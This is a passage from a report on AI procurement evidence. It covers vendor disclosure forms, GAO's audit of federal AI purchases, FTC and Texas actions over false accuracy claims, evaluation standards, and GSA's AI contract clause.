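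An important independent test does not include the largest vendors. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. LawSites' *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that all four scored higher than a group of human lawyers and within four points of each other. With 200 questions, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no clear reason to pay for a specialist product to get better answers. A firm might still prefer one for other reasons, such as confidentiality.

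Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders appeared in the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Unlike the buyers in Dye's model, law firms know that a hidden result exists, which should make them much more suspicious. But they don't know whose it is, so the suspicion falls equally on every absent vendor, including those that never took the test.

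A law firm buying a tool in late 2026 has much less evidence than a hospital buying Epic's second version. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study measures a different task. The rates of 17% to 33% describe products from 2024 and may be too high or too low for their successors. Firms can get more relevant evidence by testing a tool on research questions that their own lawyers have already answered and checked, much as Tufts ran the sepsis model silently on its own patients.

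## What the records of AI purchases show

An organisation choosing which AI products to try on its own work relies mainly on what vendors send it. Many American local governments now ask every vendor the same questions. Researchers have studied the answers, federal auditors have reviewed larger purchases, and regulators have criticised some vendors for figures they couldn't support.

### What vendors answer when a government asks

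The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments founded in 2023, has grown to more than 600 public bodies. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a product, including how they measure its performance and how well it currently performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

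Two of the researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Disclosure on performance was about as poor. Vendors gave no results on 21 forms, although on 18 of those they named or described a metric, such as accuracy. The remaining forms had figures, but often with little detail about the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors had used a public dataset, so a city would struggle to compare two products even when both forms had figures.

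An agency can learn something when a vendor names a metric but gives no number. In Dye's model of disclosure, buyers can't tell a seller who is hiding a result from one who has none. But a vendor that knows which metric applies could presumably measure it, so the agency should ask for the result, the number of test cases and the source of those cases. If the vendor still doesn't provide these, it either never ran the test or doesn't want to share the outcome, and the agency should be wary either way.

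Some vendors answered the question about performance with business results. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Buyers care about time, but such a figure can mislead without an error rate. If a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 12 with the tool, the saving is 80%. If staff then need 40 minutes to check and correct the draft, the saving falls to 8 minutes, or 13%.

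### Why vendors treat the form as advertising

The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors generally have to submit one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. Its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that the answers are accurate. A vendor therefore gets publicity from any complete form and loses little by leaving out the numbers. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers don't ask for much more. A finance specialist at one city said, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know how the product would solve the city's problem. That is a reasonable question, but a vendor can answer it without giving any measurements.

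Vendors also worry that their answers to governments may reach competitors through public records laws. Several regarded their prompts and methods as their main advantage. Others had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and couldn't describe the training data because they had never seen it.

These reasons justify withholding prompts or training details, but they are weak reasons to withhold test results. A competitor learns almost nothing about how a product works from the fact that it answered 412 of 500 questions correctly. A company that builds on GPT-4 can still test its own product. The greater risk for an honest vendor is that the registry will show its 82% score beside a rival's claim of "high accuracy". Sellers have a reason to disclose ordinary results only if buyers assume the worst about sellers who disclose nothing, and nothing in the coalition's process makes buyers assume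 that.

Kuehnert and colleagues still argue that the form is worth having because it starts a conversation. One vendor, asked when its system performs poorly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". An agency can then describe its own use and ask for results on it. Another vendor wrote that it controls bias through mandatory human review, so a buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. A city privacy specialist said one vendor willingly gave imperfect answers because it knew the questions weren't a trap.

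The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence about missing results. It comes from interviews, and nobody has compared purchases made with and without the form. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, although they advised it against certifying products based on the form alone. The vendors they interviewed had at most 200 employees, so the largest AI developers may behave differently. A conversation also helps only if the buyer knows what to ask, and both vendors and officials acknowledged that many agencies lack that expertise.

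A trial lets buyers rely less on the vendor's candour. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) notes that contracts generally bar customers from examining the model itself, but customers can still check its outputs. Chile's national digital agency, for example, checks vendors' claims in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

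### Thirteen federal purchases

Federal agencies have more money and staff than most cities, but they report similar difficulties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases for its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The buyers were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible.

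GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they don't represent federal purchases in general. It also relied on documents and officials' accounts, and didn't test the products itself. Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department all reported the same six difficulties, which included finding experts, defining requirements and testing. Their answers matched partly because GAO kept the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed that the others had them too. A serious problem at only one agency would not have made the list.

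The difficulties make one another worse. Officials buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. Without criteria, a buyer can't tell which test results matter. GSA got a chatbot as part of its building-maintenance software because the vendor offered it as an extra, so GSA had set no requirements to test it against. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), short of time, used an existing contract to get a tool to help communities plan for disasters. Its officials said this meant they couldn't require the vendor to test further after the award.

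### A suicide-risk tool that added too little

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired a company to build the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that staff could alert crisis responders. The VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

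GAO gives no accuracy figures for SoKat, and the tool may have detected warning signs well. An accuracy figure alone couldn't have told the VA whether to buy it, because the VA needed to know how many veterans it would find that existing tools missed. Suppose a new tool finds 80 of every 100 veterans at risk. If the existing tools already find 68 of those 80, the new one adds 12. To measure this, a buyer has to run the new and existing tools on the same responses, then count the cases only the new tool catches and the false alarms it adds.

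This was better than discovering the problem after years of use. According to its own officials, the VA's mistake was failing to write down what it had learned. The people running its several other AI projects for preventing suicide could have used SoKat's results to set the standard a new tool must beat.

### A damage model that confused types of dwelling

FEMA bought a model that estimated structural damage after disasters from aerial images. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing between types of dwellings, and expected it to make more mistakes on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said. FEMA later extended its use of the vendor for 12 months, and GAO warned that staff elsewhere might rely on the same contract without knowing about these weaknesses. By February 2026, Homeland Security officials reported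 that FEMA had retired the system, but GAO doesn't give the reason.

A single accuracy figure can hide a fault like this. Suppose a model assesses damage correctly for 95% of detached houses and 60% of mobile homes. It will score 88% on a test set with four houses for every mobile home, but the same model will score 77.5% in a district where half of the dwellings are mobile homes. FEMA could have asked for separate results for each type of dwelling, and for a test on images from a region that the vendor hadn't used in training. It could then have estimated the model's performance in a new disaster from the mix of buildings in the affected area.

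### What Maven's managers changed

Maven is a military programme that analyses images to identify possible targets, which people then assess. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, told GAO that the lack of requirements left them unable to hold vendors to account for the weekly deliveries they needed. The officials are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

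Maven's managers also gave fairly small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger ones. If every vendor processes the same images and the buyer counts errors by the same rule, the scores can be compared, which is rarely true of the vendors' own figures. The winner will probably still do slightly worse later. With five equally good vendors, the best trial result will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 3.5 points if the standard error is 3 points. A second test of the winner on new images would correct for this.

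GSA does something similar for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to chat models from several companies. It runs the same set of tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. GAO presents both programmes as examples to learn from, but it relied on what their managers reported and didn't measure whether the programmes ended up with better products.

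### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered security scanners to over 800 schools in 40 American states. In late 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, accused the company of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. Evolv had also advertised labour savings of 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the scanners had reportedly missed. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

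Both of Evolv's main promises could look true in separate demonstrations, because its scanners ignore laptops at a low sensitivity and find more knives at a high one. A school needs to know the false alarm rate and the detection rate at the same setting. If the 50% means that half of the people without weapons set off an alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to make 500 checks each morning. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take more than four hours of staff time, which could easily use up the promised savings. Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which made its system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to replace.

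A school district could have learned much of this in a few mornings before signing a contract. Staff could have carried several kinds of knives through the scanner among ordinary bags, keeping its setting fixed, and counted the misses and false alarms. About 60 passes without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the scanner misses no more than one in 20 such knives. A district that couldn't arrange this test safely could have asked an independent laboratory for the miss and false alarm rates.

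Evolv's contracts generally lasted several years, so schools that discovered the problem late couldn't easily leave. The proposed settlement let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but many customers stayed. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* summarises an article by the news outlet Hunterbrook in which schools and other venues reported high satisfaction and successful detections. Hunterbrook's affiliated fund held Evolv shares. The reports may well be sincere, but a school sees every weapon the scanner finds and hardly any that it misses, so even widespread satisfaction is poor evidence about the miss rate.

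### An advertising service that didn't listen

Small businesses have fewer ways to check a vendor than a school district does. From 2023, Cox Media Group sold them a service called Active Listening. Cox and two partners claimed to use a proprietary algorithm to capture and analyse people's conversations for advertising, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). The FTC alleged that the claims were false. The three companies agreed in May 2026 to pay $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000 over fake AI listening* (2026) reports that Cox's $880,000 share will go to its customers.

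A customer who compared sales before and after buying the service wouldn't have uncovered the deception, because ordinary targeted advertising can also raise sales. The customer would have had to test the mechanism itself, for example by choosing an unusual product, having consenting volunteers talk about it near their devices, and asking Cox to pick those volunteers out from a larger group. If Cox did no better than chance, or refused to try, the customer would have had good reason not to buy. An accuracy figure from the vendor would have been worthless, since the FTC's case was that the advertised ability didn't exist.

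### Purchases that better evidence wouldn't have saved

Some purchases go wrong because of contract terms, which no performance test could reveal. FEMA's officials couldn't share the damage model's results with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. The Army rejected an offer of targeting software for its new combat vehicles because of the price, which was around $300,000 per vehicle a year, or more than $500 million annually for the fleet. Demanding more benchmark results won't solve problems like these.

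A supplier may also be unable to pay the refunds it guarantees. The FTC alleged that Air AI, which sold business services to entrepreneurs and small firms, had misrepresented the likely earnings, the performance of its services and its refund guarantees. The settlement, announced in March 2026, included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the company and its owners couldn't afford it and will pay $50,000. In Grossman's theory of warranties, a good seller can prove its quality by offering a guarantee, but this works only if the seller can pay. A buyer relying on a refund should therefore check the vendor's finances, or hold back part of the price until the product has met an agreed standard.

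Evolv, by contrast, was an operating company with a working product. The schools' problem was mostly a lack of evidence, since they had claims about detection and false alarms but apparently no reliable measurement of both together. FEMA's damage model had problems with both its evidence and its contract, and solving one would not have solved the other.

### Hallucinations in hospital notes

Regulators have also challenged precise figures. Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and fewer than one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same rate. At least four large Texas hospitals used its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton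 called the figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in September 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

The settlement didn't establish the true rate, but a hospital could have worked out how much evidence the claim required. By the $3/n$ formula for tests with no failures, reviewers would need about 300,000 summaries without a critical error to support a rate below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a test, but the hospitals needed to know how many of those summaries someone had checked.

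They also needed to know whether the rate counted errors per statement or per summary. If a summary has 50 statements, one error in 100,000 statements means about one in every 2,000 summaries. "Critical" and "severe" need definitions too. Pieces complained, fairly, that the industry has no agreed way to classify hallucinations, but that also makes such a precise rate harder to defend. A hospital can catch a serious problem with a much rougher measurement. If its doctors checked 300 summaries and found two critical errors, they would have good reason to reject a claimed rate of one in 100,000.

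### Face recognition and text detection

Customers of IntelliVision, a face recognition company, could have checked a claim without running any test. IntelliVision told trade customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market, and its website promised "zero gender or racial bias". It had submitted its algorithms to NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes its test results. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, none of the algorithms was among NIST's 100 best in December 2023 on false non-matches, where software fails to recognise two images of the same person, and error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also advertised training on millions of faces, but it used images of about 100,000 people and variants generated from them.

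A low rank on one metric doesn't make software bad, and a home security firm might be satisfied with the 150th-best algorithm at a low price. But a buyer who checked NIST's website would have known the software's rank. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote separately that the claim about bias was also deceptive because the software had substantially different error rates. A company that uses "zero bias" to mean something other than equal error rates has to tell its customers what it means.

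Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate without adequate support, according to *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (Goodman and Metrey, 2025). The company told customers that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model was trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing. A detector that is 98% accurate on student essays could be far less accurate on a marketing department's blog, much as Epic's first sepsis model did worse in some hospitals than in others.

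A customer could have checked this with 50 texts of the kind it planned to scan, some written by people it knew and some by a chatbot. If the detector were 98% accurate on such texts, it would make five or more mistakes in only about 0.3% of such tests. A test this small can't distinguish 98% accuracy from 95%, but it can expose a product that doesn't work on the customer's material.

### What enforcement does for a buyer

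The FTC's order lets Workado make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. A customer of any vendor can ask for the same thing in a contract. But the order binds only Workado, and regulators usually act late. IntelliVision began making its claims in 2018, about six years before the FTC's complaint, and Cox settled about three years after launching Active Listening in 2023. A settlement is also not a finding that the product failed. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and a settlement usually means that no court tests the allegations.

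The change of administration in 2025 doesn't seem to have ended this kind of enforcement, since the Workado order and the cases against Air AI and Cox all came after it. In December 2025 the FTC did set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), that case was about whether users might misuse the tool to write fake reviews, not false claims about accuracy. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that a statement the FTC proposed in July is about developers altering their models' outputs, while earlier initiatives mostly addressed deceptive claims about what AI can do.

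### Why the known failures aren't a random sample

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often vendors' claims are false. GAO's review doesn't give a failure rate for federal AI purchases. Three of the 13 systems it reviewed are no longer in use, but GAO picked the systems for variety, including different stages of a product's life, and agencies sometimes retire systems that worked. The FTC's list of AI cases is even less representative. It includes sellers of get-rich schemes such as Ecommerce Empire Builders, whose customers lost money for reasons that had little to do with the accuracy of any AI system.

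Some false claims are also easier to catch than others. A single counterexample disproves a claim of "all weapons" or "zero bias", and anyone could check IntelliVision's ranking on a public website. A claim of "up to 90% accuracy in internal testing" is much harder to disprove. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent absolute claims, and enforcement may push vendors towards vague ones. Successful purchases rarely attract an investigation. The Open Contracting Partnership reports that, at the US agency that runs Medicare, a chatbot cut the time to create a support ticket from 20 minutes to one and a purchasing tool saves about $3 million a month. It chose these as examples of good practice, so they aren't a random sample either.

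Agencies could produce better data from their own purchases, but GAO found that none of the four whose purchases it reviewed required staff to record lessons systematically. Officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. In the laboratory game by Jin, Luca and Martin, many buyers became sceptical enough of silent sellers only after repeated feedback. A government that buys hundreds of systems could get that feedback, but only if its offices pass on what they learn. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons. If they also record uneventful purchases, with the vendor's figure beside what the agency later measured, other buyers can see how often such figures prove accurate.

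## Standards and purchasing rules meant to make evidence comparable

An agency's record of a vendor's figure beside its own measurement helps other buyers only if both numbers measure the same thing. A standard can help by specifying what a developer reports, how it runs the test, or who may see the test data.

Each kind of rule addresses a different problem. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond differ only in how they count refusals, so a rule requiring those counts to be reported would be enough to let readers work out either score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a set of coding tasks halved when the harness changed, and only a rule about how to run the test would have made those scores comparable. Rules that keep tests secret address training towards the test, which may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lower score on recent software flaws.

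No standard can make a public test resemble a particular buyer's work, but purchasing rules can give the buyer the right to run its own tests.

### A common record for every result

Every Eval Ever, the project behind the results repository that Batzner and colleagues describe, is both a database and a reporting standard. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that each result becomes a machine-readable record with four parts: who produced the result and how, which model the evaluator tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can also attach the model's answer to each prompt.

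Suppose that developers A and B report 82.0% and 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Complete records might contain these details:

| Block | Detail | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test | A | B |
| Model | Version tested | The one on sale | The one on sale |
| Settings | Harness | A's own coding tool | A public harness |
| Settings | Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum |
| Results | Tasks | 477 | 500 |
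| Results | Attempts counted | First only | First only |
| Answers | Outcome of each task | Attached | Attached |

A reader can correct for the missing tasks. If B solved 400 of its 500 tasks but only 3 of the 23 that A left out, it solved 397 of the 477 that both ran, or 83.2%. A solved 391 of those, so B is about 1 point ahead instead of 2 points behind. The reader can't correct for the harness this way, but now knows that someone should run A's model in the public harness before anyone draws a conclusion from such a small gap.

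The project accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. A developer can still withhold its settings, but the database can flag them as missing. If two records disagree, both stay visible, and nobody can delete or quietly overwrite either one. This would have made it easier to follow OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, which Forlini had to reconstruct from archived web pages.

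Contributing is voluntary, but the project provides a program that automatically converts results from three widely used harnesses, so a developer that uses one of them has little reason to object to the work. A buyer could ask every bidder for a complete record for each score in its offer. This would work less well for multi-agent systems or contests judged by human voters, which the format only partly supports so far.

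### Guidance on running the tests

The main American guidance on how to run a benchmark is NIST AI 800-2, written by CAISI, the government testing centre that evaluated DeepSeek's models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices in this field "are only beginning to emerge."

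ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reports that a companion document, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of questions they represent, and that the two need different calculations. Suppose a model always solves the same 160 of 200 tasks and always fails the other 40. Every run gives 80%, so the standard error of its accuracy on the benchmark is zero. As an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks outside the benchmark, the same 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. A developer that publishes the first standard error without saying which one it is will appear far more certain than a developer that publishes the second.

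Guidance is least developed for agent tests, where the choice of harness matters most. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover agent tests, attempts to break a system's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. A tester could therefore follow it exactly and still produce an agent score that can't be compared with others. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft and a protocol from METR. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST findings on agent reliability that the researchers considered directly relevant to the draft.

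Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC are less relevant to buyers than they sound. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company meets them, but the certification does not cover the accuracy of its products. ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more relevant because it specifies how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into classes, such as "sepsis" and "no sepsis", though it offers little help with evaluating a coding agent. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

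MLCommons, an industry consortium, goes further by running benchmarks under its own rules. Its MLPerf tests measure how fast computers train and run AI models. In the "closed" division, everyone must use the same model, so that differences come from the hardware and its software. Companies may change the model in the "open" division. ARC Prize similarly lists results from its standard harness separately from those obtained with developers' own set-ups. MLCommons also runs a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which grades chat models on their answers to hazardous prompts. It publishes some prompts for practice and keeps others secret for the official test. No developer has to take part in MLPerf or AILuminate, so a buyer may find no result for the product it wants.

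### Keeping the test data secret

NIST also runs tests itself. Its AITE programme, launched in July 2026, tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST has long tested face recognition in a similar way, which let anyone check IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate on the market.

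A test is harder to keep secret when the model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer receives every question. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for this reason. CAISI avoided the problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the open-weight model on its own servers. With a closed model, either the developer must promise not to store or study the questions, or the tester must use new ones for every round. A promise costs less than new questions, but the tester can't easily check whether the developer has kept it.

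### What federal agencies should do before they buy

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It calls for agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract, where practicable, and to use evaluation data that the vendor can't see. The memorandum applies only to agencies, but a vendor that wants the contract has a strong reason to cooperate.

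This combination addresses most of the reasons a system may perform worse for a buyer than its reported score. All bidders face the same tasks, the agency chooses the metric, no bidder can train on the answers, and the tasks can come from the agency's own files.

Suppose an agency has 400 old benefit claims that its experts have already decided. It gives bidders 200 to configure their systems with and keeps the other 200 for the test. If a bidder's system gets 92% right on the shared claims and 84% on the hidden ones, the 8-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error of 3.2 points. The bidder has probably fitted its system to the shared claims, and the agency should expect accuracy near 84%. If the bidder had supplied the only test set, the agency would have seen only the 92%.

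An agency still needs experts to design such a test and time to run it, which some of the agencies in GAO's review lacked.

### GSA's right to keep testing

Testing a model before awarding a contract can't protect the buyer from later changes to the model. GSA, the federal government's central buyer, addressed this in a contract clause that it issued in autumn 2026 and that took effect on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking.

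The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause then overrides any conflicting terms of service, which matters for testing because vendors' standard contracts generally bar customers from examining the model.

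Will (2026) quotes the main provisions in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may run its own automated tests of a model, checking for truthfulness, bias, safety problems, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it considers relevant. It may suspend use "at any time". The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes outputs materially less truthful, worsens performance, increases bias or weakens safeguards.

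In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on what private buyers could copy, Zava (2026) writes that the right to run assessments covers the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for these tests. This right is more useful than a right to test the underlying model, because customers get the whole product. For example, the choice of hosting company alone can greatly change an open-weight model's score, and a test on the government's own machines would miss that difference.

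Zava points out that the seven days for giving notice start when the contractor identifies the change, so a warning may arrive after users have had the worse system for weeks. Contractors also have a reason not to test their updates, because they must report only the problems they know about and may find none if they don't test. The government's own tests can remedy this if agencies run them often.

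If a contractor sends a notice, it must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. An agency can use the notice to choose which tests to repeat first.

### Testing a replacement before the old model disappears

The clause also requires a contractor planning to replace a model to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new one is a major version and 15 if it is minor. An agency can then give both models the same tasks, as Miller recommends for comparing any two systems.

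The agency needs a fairly large set of tasks. Suppose the new model fails 8% of tasks that the old one passed and passes 3% that the old one failed, so it is 5 points worse overall. If $b$ and $c$ are these two shares, the standard error of the difference on $n$ tasks is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 100 tasks, this comes to 3.3 points, and the agency would usually miss the decline. The agency would need about 340 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% level. Thirty days is enough to run 340 automated tasks, but probably not to write and check them. An agency that waits for the notice before building a test will therefore gain little from the notice period.

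Many contractors resell another company's model and can't keep the old one running. When that company decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. The developer's notice can still be long enough to test a replacement. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days. But OpenAI planned to shut down its own evaluation tools on the same date, 30 November, so customers who had built their tests on those tools had to replace the tools as well.

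Another provision could help readers interpret agent scores. It requires the contractor to summarize the intermediate steps an agentic system records, including which model handled each step if that is recorded. For example, when Fable 5's filters redirect a task to Opus 4.8, a record of the switch would let customers measure how often they get the weaker model.

### What companies objected to and what GSA changed

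GSA published two drafts before the final clause. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), already cited M-25-22. It barred AI components made or controlled by non-American entities, but the June draft replaced this ban with a preference for American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft.

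Several companies objected that the clause would hold them responsible for things they couldn't control. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its platform, called this "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that publishers of open models might never see government data and couldn't meet obligations designed to protect it.

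GSA accepted much of this. Among subcontractors, the final clause binds only those that handle government data. GSA also exempted fully open models from the rules on foreign control, but not open-weight models whose developers keep their code and training data private. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays no more than 25% of the affected order's value toward removing the system.

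A reseller can't honestly guarantee the behaviour of a model it doesn't control, so these concessions seem fair. But the reseller may learn of a harmful change only from its supplier, which may have no duty to the agency if it never handles government data. Palantir can still test the models it offers, and a buyer could require regular tests in the contract.

Another dispute was over whether companies should know what the government would test. The June draft would let the government run unannounced assessments without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA to give contractors a fixed, high-level description of its benchmarks when they sign a contract. The request concerned a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles",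 a term from a 2025 executive order.

An agency can publish the metric, the passing score, the test conditions and a few sample questions while keeping the real questions secret. The contractor then knows the standard it must meet but can't memorise the answers, and it can challenge an unfair rule before losing money because of it.

GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from its AI acquisitions clause and now requires reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who welcomed the change. But contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,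 a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. The term is a poor basis for comparing products, because two agencies could interpret it differently and report very different rates for the same answers.

### Rules in Europe and elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out a way to comply. Developers of these models must evaluate them whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories commit to rigorous tests for severe risks, including enough elicitation to find what a model can really do, and to reporting the results to the EU's AI Office.

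This addresses the danger that a developer tests too weakly and reports a falsely reassuring score. It helps an ordinary buyer much less, because the evaluations concern risks such as biological weapons, not whether a model can process invoices, and the full report goes to the regulator.

Other governments focus on their own purchases. Chile tries products in its sandbox, while Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for AI that public buyers can adapt for their contracts. A clause costs less than a test environment but produces evidence only if the buyer uses the rights it creates.

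American states have made less progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. About 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages don't measure the provisions' strength, and a single well-written paragraph could give a state all the testing rights it needs.

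Kim and Kesari recommend making vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. The GovAI Coalition's experience suggests that this won't be enough, because vendors left performance results off more than half of the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined. A state would have to reject forms without results, or at least score them as if the results were poor. It should take particular care with contracts that other governments can join without running their own competition, since a weak testing clause affects every government that joins.

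### Whether standards do more harm than good

Developers will train towards any test that decides sales. A purchasing rule that named SWE-Bench Pro, for example, would have rewarded them for passing its broken tasks. This is a good argument against naming a particular public test in a regulation, but a much weaker one against rules that specify what developers must report, since a developer can't raise its score by stating its harness and token limit more clearly.

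Secret tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check them for errors. FrontierMath contained many errors even though mathematicians wrote it, and an agency that never publishes its questions may never find its own errors. The agency could publish each set of questions when it replaces them, so that vendors can dispute the old results without seeing the new test.

Fixed compliance costs favour large vendors. If documentation and legal work cost $50,000 a year, they would take 5% of the revenue from a $1 million annual contract but only 0.05% from a $100 million one. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the first draft's demands for compliance evidence, descriptions of bias tests and lists of known limitations, all of which involve fixed costs. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, welcomed several of GSA's revisions but asked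 for a phased timetable and warned of disproportionate burdens.

Rules about test results can also help small vendors. A little-known company with a good product gains more from a trusted comparison than a famous one does, because buyers have no other reason to believe the company. Small companies suffer if every bidder must commission its own study, but if the agency runs one test on all bidders, they may only have to provide access. Reusing results also saves money. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing the results in its database could cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

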